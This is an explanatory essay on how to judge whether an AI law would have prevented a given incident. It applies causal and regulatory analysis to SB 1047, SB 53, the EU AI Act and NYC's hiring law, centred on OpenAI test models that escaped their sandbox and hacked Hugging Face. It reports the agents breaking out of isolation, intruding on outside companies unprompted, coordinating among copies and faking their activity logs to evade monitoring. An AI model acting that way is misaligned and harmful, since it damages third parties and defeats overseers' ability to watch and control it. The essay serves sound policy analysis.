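# Would a given rule have prevented a given AI incident, and how to tell

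## What it means to ask whether a rule would have prevented an incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, said the incident would have been covered by SB 1047, his AI safety bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom's office replied that the governor had since signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53.

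After many harmful events, supporters of a rule say it would have prevented the harm, and opponents say it would have changed nothing. Both claims are counterfactuals, meaning they describe what would have happened if something had been different, in this case if the rule had been in place. Nobody can observe that, so both sides have to argue from what they know about the actual events.

The claims also vary in strength, often without anyone noticing, and evidence for one does little to support the others. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, collected several of them for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Wiener said that the event fell within the bill's text. A law can cover an event and still fail to prevent it, just as speed limits cover speeding accidents without preventing them all. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy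 group Encode AI, went further and said that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and to a duty on companies to prevent such losses of control. A former OpenAI employee said that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by roughly two years.

### What counts as an incident

Whether a rule would have prevented an incident depends on what counts as an incident, and the two best-known definitions differ. One of them, used by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, covers both harm and near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which sets the database's editorial rules, defines near harm as a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm but was cut short by something outside the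 system. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is a near harm, but it usually isn't one if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) gives Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an example of a near harm that the database lists as an incident.

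The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if actual harm occurs. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses separately as "AI hazards".

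The choice of definition can reverse the answer to whether a rule would have prevented an incident. Atherton and McGregor describe a phone scam with a cloned voice in which a bank employee steps in as the victim is about to transfer money. If a rule had required the bank to question the transfer, then under the OECD's definition it would have prevented an incident and left only a hazard. Under the database's definition, the incident would still have happened, but the rule would have changed how it ended. It is safer to ask whether the rule would have prevented a particular harm, here the loss of the money.

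Statutes use even narrower terms. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that none defines "incident" in general. The EU act defines a "serious incident", mainly by harm that has occurred. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident", which a frontier developer (a maker of the most advanced models) must report to the state. An event can therefore appear in every public database without triggering any legal duty.

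The AI Incident Database records public allegations without determining whether they are true, so anyone who uses an entry to argue that a rule would have helped still has to establish what happened.

### What counts as a rule

The claim that "regulation would have stopped this" is too vague to test. A rule here means a binding requirement that states its text, who must follow it, when it takes effect and the penalty for breaking it. It may be in force, proposed or rejected.

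Asking whether SB 1047 would have prevented an incident requires first choosing a version of the bill, because the versions covered different models. An early draft covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the bill's computing threshold. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the *Washington University Law Review*, political pressure led to the removal of that clause by the summer of 2024. The bill that reached the governor applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train.

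Working from a news summary carries a similar risk of testing the wrong rule. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described SB 53's reporting duty as limited to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and must materially raise catastrophic risk.

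Whose conduct a rule could have changed depends on whom it applies to. SB 1047 would have applied to developers of large models, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng objected that it should have targeted people who misuse models. The rule's start date determines how long the people it covers had to comply before the incident. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 1047 never took effect, so anyone who claims it would have prevented an incident in 2026 has to suppose that Newsom signed it in September 2024, and then say which of its duties would have been in force by the day of the incident.

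The definition of a rule should include how it is enforced, because penalties are one reason people comply. Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, reported that the amended SB 1047 included civil penalties and required the attorney general to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol. The same duties without penalties would have been a different rule, perhaps with a different effect.

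### The but-for test and the four links

The usual test of causation is the but-for test, under which A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. Suppose a thief takes a bicycle from an unlocked shed. If a lock would have kept the thief out, the missing lock is a but-for cause of the theft. So are the thief's decision to steal and the owner's decision to leave the bicycle there. The test can identify many causes of the same event and does not rank them.

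Atherton and McGregor use a version of the test to decide whether an event belongs in their database. They ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. Asking about prevention means keeping the AI system and adding a rule, so even a clear answer to their question doesn't show whether the rule would have prevented the harm.

A rule also affects harm only indirectly. If the city council had required locks on shared bicycle sheds, there would be four causal links between the text of that rule and the bicycle.

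1. **The rule applies.** This shed counts as shared, and the requirement was in force on the night of the theft.
2. **Someone acts differently.** The landlord fits a lock because of the rule, and the residents use it.
3. **The changed action breaks the sequence of causes.** The lock keeps this thief out. Against a thief who lives in the building and has a key, it does nothing.
4. **The harm does not come by another route.** The thief does not climb through the shed window, or take the same bicycle from the street the next morning.

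The rule would have prevented the theft only if all four links hold, so a single failed link is enough to show that it would not have. Someone arguing that the rule would have worked therefore has much more to prove than someone arguing the opposite. The difference grows when the links are uncertain, because their probabilities multiply.

A sceptic can dispute a single step in the argument that a rule would have prevented an incident, as the criticisms of SB 1047 surveyed in the law review note show. The cost threshold could leave cheaply trained models outside the rule. Developers would assess their own risks, so they might comply on paper and change little. AI systems develop unpredictably, so even a careful assessment might miss the fault that causes the harm. Newsom's veto message added that smaller, specialised models outside the bill might be just as dangerous, so the harm could still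 occur through one of them.

Any one of these would be enough, but only if it held for the incident in dispute. If the incident involved an expensive model, it doesn't matter that cheap models might fall outside the bill. A critic also has to show that a link would have failed. A reason to doubt the link weakens the claim that the rule would have prevented the incident, but it doesn't prove that the rule wouldn't have.

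### The range of possible answers

The answer to whether a rule would have prevented an incident often lies between yes and no. In the case of the shed, the rule might have made the theft impossible or changed nothing. If some thieves carry bolt cutters, the lock might only have made the theft less likely. With a chain on each bicycle as well, the thief might have left with a wheel instead of the whole bicycle. If the rule had also required a weekly check of the shed, the residents might have learned of the theft in days instead of a month.

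The first answer, certain prevention, is rarely justified because every link in the causal chain must be beyond doubt. The claim that a rule would have made an incident less likely is more modest but harder to check, because a single event either happened or did not. Reduced severity can be described using the OECD's terms, which run from hazard through incident and serious incident to disaster. A rule can move an event down that scale without strictly preventing it.

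Earlier detection needs separate treatment because some rules can offer little else. SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A duty to report begins after the event, so whatever good the report does, it does by limiting the damage or by helping someone stop the next incident. (The prospect of having to report may make a company more careful beforehand, but that is a claim about changed behaviour and needs its own evidence.)

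Calling a rule "futile" can mean that it would not have prevented the harm or that it would have had no effect at all. To show the second, a critic must show that the harm would still have occurred and that the rule would not have reduced it or led to its earlier discovery.

People who agree about the facts can still disagree about these answers. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of when people can halt AI systems, had two AI models independently classify cases from the AI Incident Database. The models agreed on what stop, if any, had occurred in about 80% of the cases, but on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60%. Agreement between two models does not prove that either is right, but one would expect it to drop when the question changes from what happened to what could have happened. Whether a stop was feasible is also easier to judge than whether a given law would have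 led anyone to use it.

### What to compare the rule with

A counterfactual compares what happens with the rule to what happens without it, and people tend to describe only the first. If half of the residents already chained their bicycles inside the shed and the police already patrolled the street, the effect of the council's rule is whatever a lock adds to the chains and patrols. Comparing the lock with no protection would credit the rule with the effects of other people's precautions.

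Economists who assess regulations compare the world with a rule to a baseline, which the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance to its analysts defines as "the best assessment of the way the world would evolve" without the regulation (EPA, 2024). The baseline includes existing rules and programmes and expected changes in technology and behaviour, and it should describe the likely course of events. The White House's instructions to federal agencies are similar. GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), at George Washington University, compared the 2003 version with a proposed revision and found that under both, agencies should consider how far people comply with existing rules. The more compliance an analyst assumes, the less a new rule will appear to achieve.

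For the Hugging Face dispute, the baseline has at least three parts.

Whether a new rule would have made a difference depends partly on existing law. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would likely violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It is less clear whether that act covers a break-in that no person ordered, but a new rule that merely forbade hacking would have added little to it. A rule about how companies contain models during tests could have added more.

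The baseline also includes voluntary measures. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the incident, but on terms that kept them from assessing the company's safeguards. SB 1047 would have required yearly third-party audits, so its contribution here is the difference between regular, compulsory access and the limited access that OpenAI granted afterwards. Voluntary measures also change. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. A baseline drawn from the companies' 2024 promises would include precautions that some no longer took in 2026.

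Newsom's spokesperson complained to Mission Local that its questions ignored SB 53, the later law, and the complaint is methodologically sound. The veto of SB 1047 led to SB 53, so the right comparison is between SB 1047 and a 2026 in which California already had an AI safety law. SB 53 left out SB 1047's third-party audits and shutdown requirement, so those are the natural places to look for a difference. But if Newsom had signed SB 1047, the legislature might never have passed SB 53, so a fair account would also subtract whatever good SB 53 has done.

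If a rule was already in force when the incident happened, the analyst has to imagine the world without the rule rather than with it. The rule did not prevent this incident, but it may have made the incident milder. It may also have prevented others, which appear in no database because they never happened.

Even with good data, analysts find the baseline hard to reconstruct after the fact. EPA reports that retrospective studies of its regulations are relatively rare, and that analysts have struggled to form a reasonable counterfactual and to separate a rule's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. One technique it lists is to compare regulated plants with similar unregulated ones, where the data allow. A single AI incident at one of a handful of leading companies has no such comparison group, so most of the evidence has to come from the details of the incident itself.

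## Whether the rule would have applied to the incident

A rule that put no duty on anyone involved in an incident could hardly have prevented it, so the first link is the natural place to start. It also requires less guesswork than the other three, because an analyst can settle most of it by comparing the rule's text with the facts.

Legal texts usually tie a duty to six elements, and any one of them can keep a rule from applying. The council's rule about locks on shared sheds might bind only landlords, while this shed belongs to a residents' association (the actor). It might cover only sheds above a certain size (in an AI law, this element is the system) or only sheds within the city (the place). It might have taken effect a week after the theft (the date). The duty might arise only once a resident complains (the trigger), and the rule might exclude historic buildings (the exemption).

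Most laws contain several duties, each with its own elements. If the council required locks from January and weekly checks from the following year, only the lock duty applied to a theft that March. People who disagree about whether "the law" applied may each be right about a different provision.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In the early summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, using a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public on 9 July, and the other was a more capable prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity, to measure their full ability, and that it had isolated the test environment. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers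 to the problems, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to take them, without any person telling them to.

Many copies of the models worked at once. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 of these agents found a message board that agents were using inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 later joined the attack. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for California legislators, reports 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents also got into other companies' services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that these included the environment of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

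Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. In late August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits it had allowed to investigate, published their findings. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the financial harm as limited and reports no physical injury.

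### Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report it

SB 53 fairly clearly covers the actor, place and date of the incident. It puts the reporting duty on any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. California officials treated OpenAI as one. The definition has no geographic limit, and the law had been in force for six months when the incident happened.

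The system element is less certain, because the duty covers only models above the computing threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that public data are not enough to determine whether the prototype crossed it. GPT-5.6 Sol took part too, so the element is unmet only if neither model crossed the threshold, which would be surprising for the best models of a leading company in 2026.

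The trigger and its exemption remain to be checked. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines in four parts.

**Stolen or altered weights.** Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights counts if it "results in death or bodily injury". This part doesn't cover the incident, because OpenAI's models went after test answers, not weights, and nobody was hurt.

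SB 53 describes catastrophic harm as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" and defines such a risk by both conduct and scale. The conduct can be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight", or escaping the control of the developer or user. The scale is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack matches two of the three kinds of conduct but caused far less harm than the definition requires.

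**Loss of control.** The statute counts a loss of control only if it causes "death or bodily injury", although most people would say that OpenAI lost control of its models. Earlier drafts had a wider definition. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from the last days before the bill passed, lists a late amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". An analyst working from an older draft might get the opposite answer.

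The deception part is the only one that requires no injury or damage, and the only one in real dispute. The model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the episode must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The evidence on whether the models deceived OpenAI changed over the summer. In July, when little more than the companies' first statements was public, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and noted that nobody outside knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's report later found, according to Mission Local's summary, that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log that the developer uses to watch the agent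 comes close to the plain meaning of the clause.

SB 53 exempts only evaluations designed to draw out the deception itself. OpenAI's test was designed to draw out hacking skill on set problems, and Arnold and Llerena consider it arguably outside the exemption. Mission Local overstated the exemption by describing the law as covering incidents that "happen outside of an evaluation", which would rule this one out.

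They see the requirement of increased catastrophic risk as the hardest to satisfy. They argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious, and that a break-in with limited losses is far from mass injury. On the other hand, the agents displayed two of the kinds of conduct that the statute treats as potential sources of catastrophe. Much depends on what the risk is compared with, which the text doesn't specify. The incident was strong evidence of higher risk than OpenAI believed its models posed in May, but it may be weaker evidence of higher risk than other models of similar power pose.

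California's emergency services office, Cal OES, receives the reports. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, whether any had arrived. Snow replied that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He had already told the committee that the public knew of the incident through voluntary disclosure. Bauer-Kahan then listed the thresholds, including 50 people or a billion dollars, and neither she nor Snow mentioned deception. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to classify the incident legally until the company had finished its investigation.

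Snow's answer is clearly right about the three parts of the definition that require harm. On deception, Snow gave no reasons and answered before METR published its findings. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company", which is true but does not identify which part of the definition the incident did not meet. An agency's reading does not bind a court, so an analyst can say only that the state treated the incident as outside the reporting duty and that the text leaves room for another view.

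If the duty did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident, because a developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. Axios reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, that staff traced it to agents moving through its network, and that the staff on call let the test continue. If that counts as discovery, the report was due on 12 July, while the attack on Hugging Face was still under way. If the 15 days run from OpenAI's public disclosure instead, the report was due on 5 August.

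### The SB 53 duties that did apply

The dispute over reporting has drawn attention away from the rest of the law, much of which applied to OpenAI throughout. Several duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI's revenue is far above that threshold.

| Duty under SB 53 | Did it apply to OpenAI in July 2026? |
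|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework for frontier models and comply with it | Yes, including for models in internal use |
| Send Cal OES regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report when deploying a new frontier model | Yes for GPT-5.6 Sol; no for the prototype, which OpenAI did not deploy |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes |
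| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes as a standing duty; Cal OES considered that this incident did not trigger it |

The framework matters most for prevention because developers must have one before anything goes wrong. It must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". That fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did. The claim that SB 53 "did not apply" to the Hugging Face incident is therefore true of only one provision.

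A duty can apply to a developer and still require little of it. According to the Assembly staff analysis, SB 53 sets no standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risk. LawAI adds that the summaries for Cal OES contain whatever assessments a company chooses to make, so a company that assesses less closely has less to report. Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is a question of conduct, which belongs to the second link.

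Laws that do not mention AI have their own conditions for applying. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general is investigating whether the company's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" broke the state's consumer protection law. The investigation does not depend on a computing threshold or the number of people injured, but it may face difficulty because the prototype behind most of the attack was not a product consumers could buy.

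### Whether a different text would have covered it

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents while training or evaluating them. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited an expert who thought the request might also burden OpenAI's competitors.

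Whatever OpenAI's motives, its wording would cover the Hugging Face attack, because the models got past another company's defences and took answers from its database. It is less clear whether the wording would cover a model that evades OpenAI's own controls but threatens no outside company. LawAI's proposed amendment would cover that case, by making a model's circumvention of its developer's controls reportable whether or not harm follows. LawAI prefers criteria based on events that anyone can observe, because a company cannot be confident when an incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

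New York's RAISE Act was not in force at the time of the July incident. The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reported that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. Sidhu and colleagues found that its final version adopted SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, replacing an earlier test tied to 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. If the act had been in force in July, OpenAI could therefore have made the same argument about deception as under SB 53, but with a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena.

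### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents, and confusing them can give the wrong answer. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to run critical infrastructure. The reporting deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. A model attempting a hacking test in a company's own research environment does not look like a high-risk system of this kind.

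The July incident also came too early for Article 73. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, wrote in January that the European Commission's guidelines on the article would come into force in August 2026. The Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the act's rules for high-risk systems. A postponement would not change the result for the July incident, but anyone testing Article 73 on a later incident needs the timetable as amended.

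Article 55 is the better candidate. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The act set the duties on general-purpose models to start in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement to start a year later. LawAI records that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but this does not prove that it had to, because a company may report out of caution.

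Read literally, the act's definition of a serious incident may not cover the data theft. The definition dates from before the drafters added rules for models, and it lists harms that AI *systems* might cause: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks only the property category could plausibly apply, but "property" here appears to mean physical objects, which would exclude data.

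The Commission reads the duty more widely. Its guidelines treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents, and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed has similar wording. These phrases could be read as covering only attacks on a model, but LawAI argues that the guidelines also cover attacks by a model, because one of their examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. Neither document binds a court, though the Commission has based its enforcement policy on them.

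The act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never put the prototype there. But it released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun and before the agents compromised Hugging Face. Because the definition covers a model that leads to harm "directly or indirectly", LawAI argues that Sol's part could bring the whole incident, including the prototype's role, within the act. Testing is not exempt either, since the act requires providers to test such models, including with simulated attacks.

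Together, these arguments make a respectable case that Article 55 applied, but the case depends on reading the article in light of its purpose and on the release date of the less important model. Companies may not share that reading, as OpenAI's failure to report another incident suggests. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

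### How numerical thresholds go out of date

Many AI laws use a numerical threshold to define which actors or systems they cover, and the threshold stays fixed as the technology changes. SB 1047 used two together, 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost.

The cost figure goes out of date because computing gets cheaper. If *p* is the price of one operation, and computing is the whole cost of training, the bill covers a model only when its training run uses more operations than both 10^26 and $100 million ÷ *p*. The two limits coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If the price then halves, a run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million and is no longer covered, and coverage starts at 2 × 10^26. After three halvings, it starts at 8 × 10^26. A developer could therefore train a model that the bill once covered, a few years later, and have no obligations under it.

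A threshold in operations avoids this problem but has two others. As training methods improve, a smaller run produces an equally capable model, and LawAI expects models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations to surpass today's best in the near future. Companies also keep building bigger models. The Assembly staff analysis cites a projection that some models would use about 100 times the computing power of 2023 by 2026, and about 10,000 times by 2030. A threshold that once covered only a few companies can therefore come to cover many whose models are no longer near the frontier, while missing small models that are dangerous.

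Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a new company with billions from investors and few customers could train a leading model and still be exempt from the framework duty. The legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million shortly before passing the bill.

A law can include a way to update its thresholds, and an analyst has to allow for it. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models with power to change by regulation which models the bill covered. To test that bill on a 2026 incident, an analyst would have to guess what the board would have done by then, as well as the size and cost of a secret prototype. A draft of SB 53 gave similar power to the attorney general, but late amendments removed it. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature each year, starting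 by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies are covered. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the legislature would have to pass another law to change its thresholds.

The gap has already appeared in practice. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, and asked whether the threshold should be lowered. LawAI would instead require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, whatever their size. The prototype's computing total would then not matter, but a company that had only trained small models would still not have to report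 incidents.

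## Whether anyone would have acted differently because of the rule

A rule can apply to a company without changing what the company does. The second link holds only if, before the harm occurs, someone does something because of the rule that they would not otherwise have done. An analyst therefore needs to name a person, or at least a job, and a date. "OpenAI would have been more careful" is too vague to check, but an investigator could check "The staff on call would have stopped the test on 27 June" against logs, instructions and witness accounts.

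### Whose decisions each type of rule changes

A ban works only on people who would otherwise do the forbidden thing. A ban on break-ins would have restrained nobody in the Hugging Face attack, because no one at OpenAI decided to break in. But banning tests of hacking ability with the safety filters off would have affected the people who planned the test, before it began.

For a required safeguard to work, at the least someone has to install it and someone, often a different person, has to use it. The council can make the landlord fit a lock, but the residents still have to lock the door. Courts have also had to deal with a worker who would not have worn the safety belt his employer failed to supply. SB 1047's shutdown requirement has the same weakness. OpenAI's staff on call let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, so they could apparently have stopped it and chose not to. A duty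 to have a shutdown switch would not have changed that choice, but a duty to stop any test after such an alert might have.

An audit can lead staff to fix problems they expect the auditors to find, and managers to act on the findings afterwards. Both effects depend on what the auditors may examine. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to examining the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. A legally required audit could have had a wider scope, but it would have helped Hugging Face only if it had taken place before the attack and covered how OpenAI isolated its tests.

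A published safety plan first affects the managers who write it, because they have to decide what to promise. Outsiders can later hold the company to those promises. Both effects are small if the plan promises little.

Liability requires a company to pay for harm it has caused but lets it choose its own precautions. Courts rule long after the harm, so liability affects those precautions only through what the company expects a court to do. A company that considers a lawsuit unlikely, or that never thought of the harm, takes no extra care.

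A duty to report incidents begins only after an incident has happened, so a report can change only what the regulator, other companies and the developer do next.

When an incident has several stages, a report on one stage can help prevent a later one. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within a day that its agents had left the test environment, someone might have stopped them before they reached Hugging Face. In that case the report would have prevented the later attack, not the escape it described.

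To test whether a reporting duty would have prevented an incident, an analyst should look for earlier incidents that the duty would have brought to light. The RubyGems uploads of May 2026 are one candidate, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report that agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website the same month. Prompt reports of both would have warned California weeks before the July attack. For the warning to help Hugging Face, an official would have had to read the reports, recognise the pattern and press OpenAI to tighten its tests, all by early July. It is easier to show that disclosure affects other companies, since Anthropic searched its own test logs after OpenAI's announcement.

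### Three ways the link fails

A rule changes less at a company that already does what the rule requires. OpenAI, for example, had a safety framework before SB 53 required one. Such a rule can still matter later by keeping the company from abandoning the practice.

**The company breaks the rule.** On 27 April 1865 a boiler exploded on the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi near Memphis. The boat was carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps, and more than 1,700 died.

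The federal Steamboat Act of 1852 had been in force for 13 years when the *Sultana* exploded. It listed the materials that builders could use for boilers, and it required inspectors to test boilers under water pressure and engineers to hold a licence. The *Sultana* was running on a badly repaired boiler, in breach of the act. Local officials carried out the inspections, and corruption and lax oversight kept the boat in service despite its known defects.

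Someone who read only the text of the 1852 act would have expected it to keep the *Sultana* in port. Congress concluded that the weakness was enforcement, and in 1871 it set up a central inspection service with uniform standards for its inspectors. For the *Sultana*, the useful comparison is between the act as local officials enforced it and the same act enforced by honest, competent inspectors.

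A company may comply only on paper, producing the required document and otherwise carrying on as before. This is harder to detect than an open breach because the public record looks the same as if the rule had worked.

### Evidence from New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few AI rules whose effect on conduct researchers have tried to measure. It bars employers from using automated tools that largely decide whom to hire or promote, unless an independent auditor has checked them for racial and gender bias. Employers must also post the results and notify applicants. The law took effect in January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it only on 5 July.

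For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. Eighteen employers, about 5%, had posted an audit, 13 had posted the notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about low-paid jobs.

The 95% of employers that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law. Each employer decides whether its tool influences decisions enough to be covered. One that posts no audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be ignoring the law, and outsiders cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

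One employer replied that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply, though it still used them elsewhere. This is direct evidence that the rule changed what an employer did. Applicants for those jobs would have avoided any bias in the tool, but not any bias in the people who replaced it.

Auditors said in interviews that some other employers had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The law sets no limit on bias, but these employers had reason to hold back because a published audit showing a large gap between groups could help someone sue. The audits that employers did post contained 386 ratios comparing how often the tools favoured different groups. Only nine were below 0.8, the level below which US regulators begin to suspect discrimination, although auditors thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below it.

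Suppose a biased hiring tool rejected an applicant in 2024. The employer could have fully complied with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a bias audit with published results, and kept using the tool. A claim that the law would have prevented the rejection therefore needs evidence that the employer would have replaced the tool after seeing the audit results, or that the applicant would have read them and applied elsewhere.

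The city's enforcement gave employers little reason to worry. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report in which the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". City staff had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached DCWP.

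### When breaking the rule is cheaper

In economists' simple model of deterrence, a company that cares only about money complies with a rule when *p* × *F* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of being caught and fined for breaking it, *F* is the fine and *C* is the cost of complying.

Local Law 144 allows fines of $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 a year. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 a year (an invented figure). Complying is cheaper on average if the employer's chance of paying the full fine is above 20,000 ÷ 547,500, or about 3.7%.

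The Comptroller's findings suggest that an applicant's phoned-in complaint has roughly a one in four chance of reaching DCWP, which may then spot about one problem in 17.

| Assumptions | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Cost of complying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hotline works as the auditors found it | 1.5% | $8,000 | $20,000 | Break the rule |
| Every call reaches DCWP | 5.9% | $32,000 | $20,000 | Comply |
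| Every call reaches DCWP, but posting the audit adds a 5% risk of a $1 million discrimination claim | 5.9% | $32,000 | $70,000 | Break the rule |

In this example, repairing a telephone line reverses the answer without any change to the law. The calculation is crude. DCWP staff would probably notice a missing audit more easily than a flawed one, and the calculation assumes that somebody complains, whereas *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints by 2024. It also leaves out other reasons companies obey laws, such as reputation, habit and the advice of cautious lawyers. A low expected fine is therefore a reason to look for evidence of compliance before assuming it, but it does not prove that a company would have broken the rule.

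SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The smallest company the law counts as a large developer takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even if it were sure to be fined for a violation, the fine would be less than a day's revenue. For companies of this size, most of the deterrence has to come from other sources, such as bad publicity.

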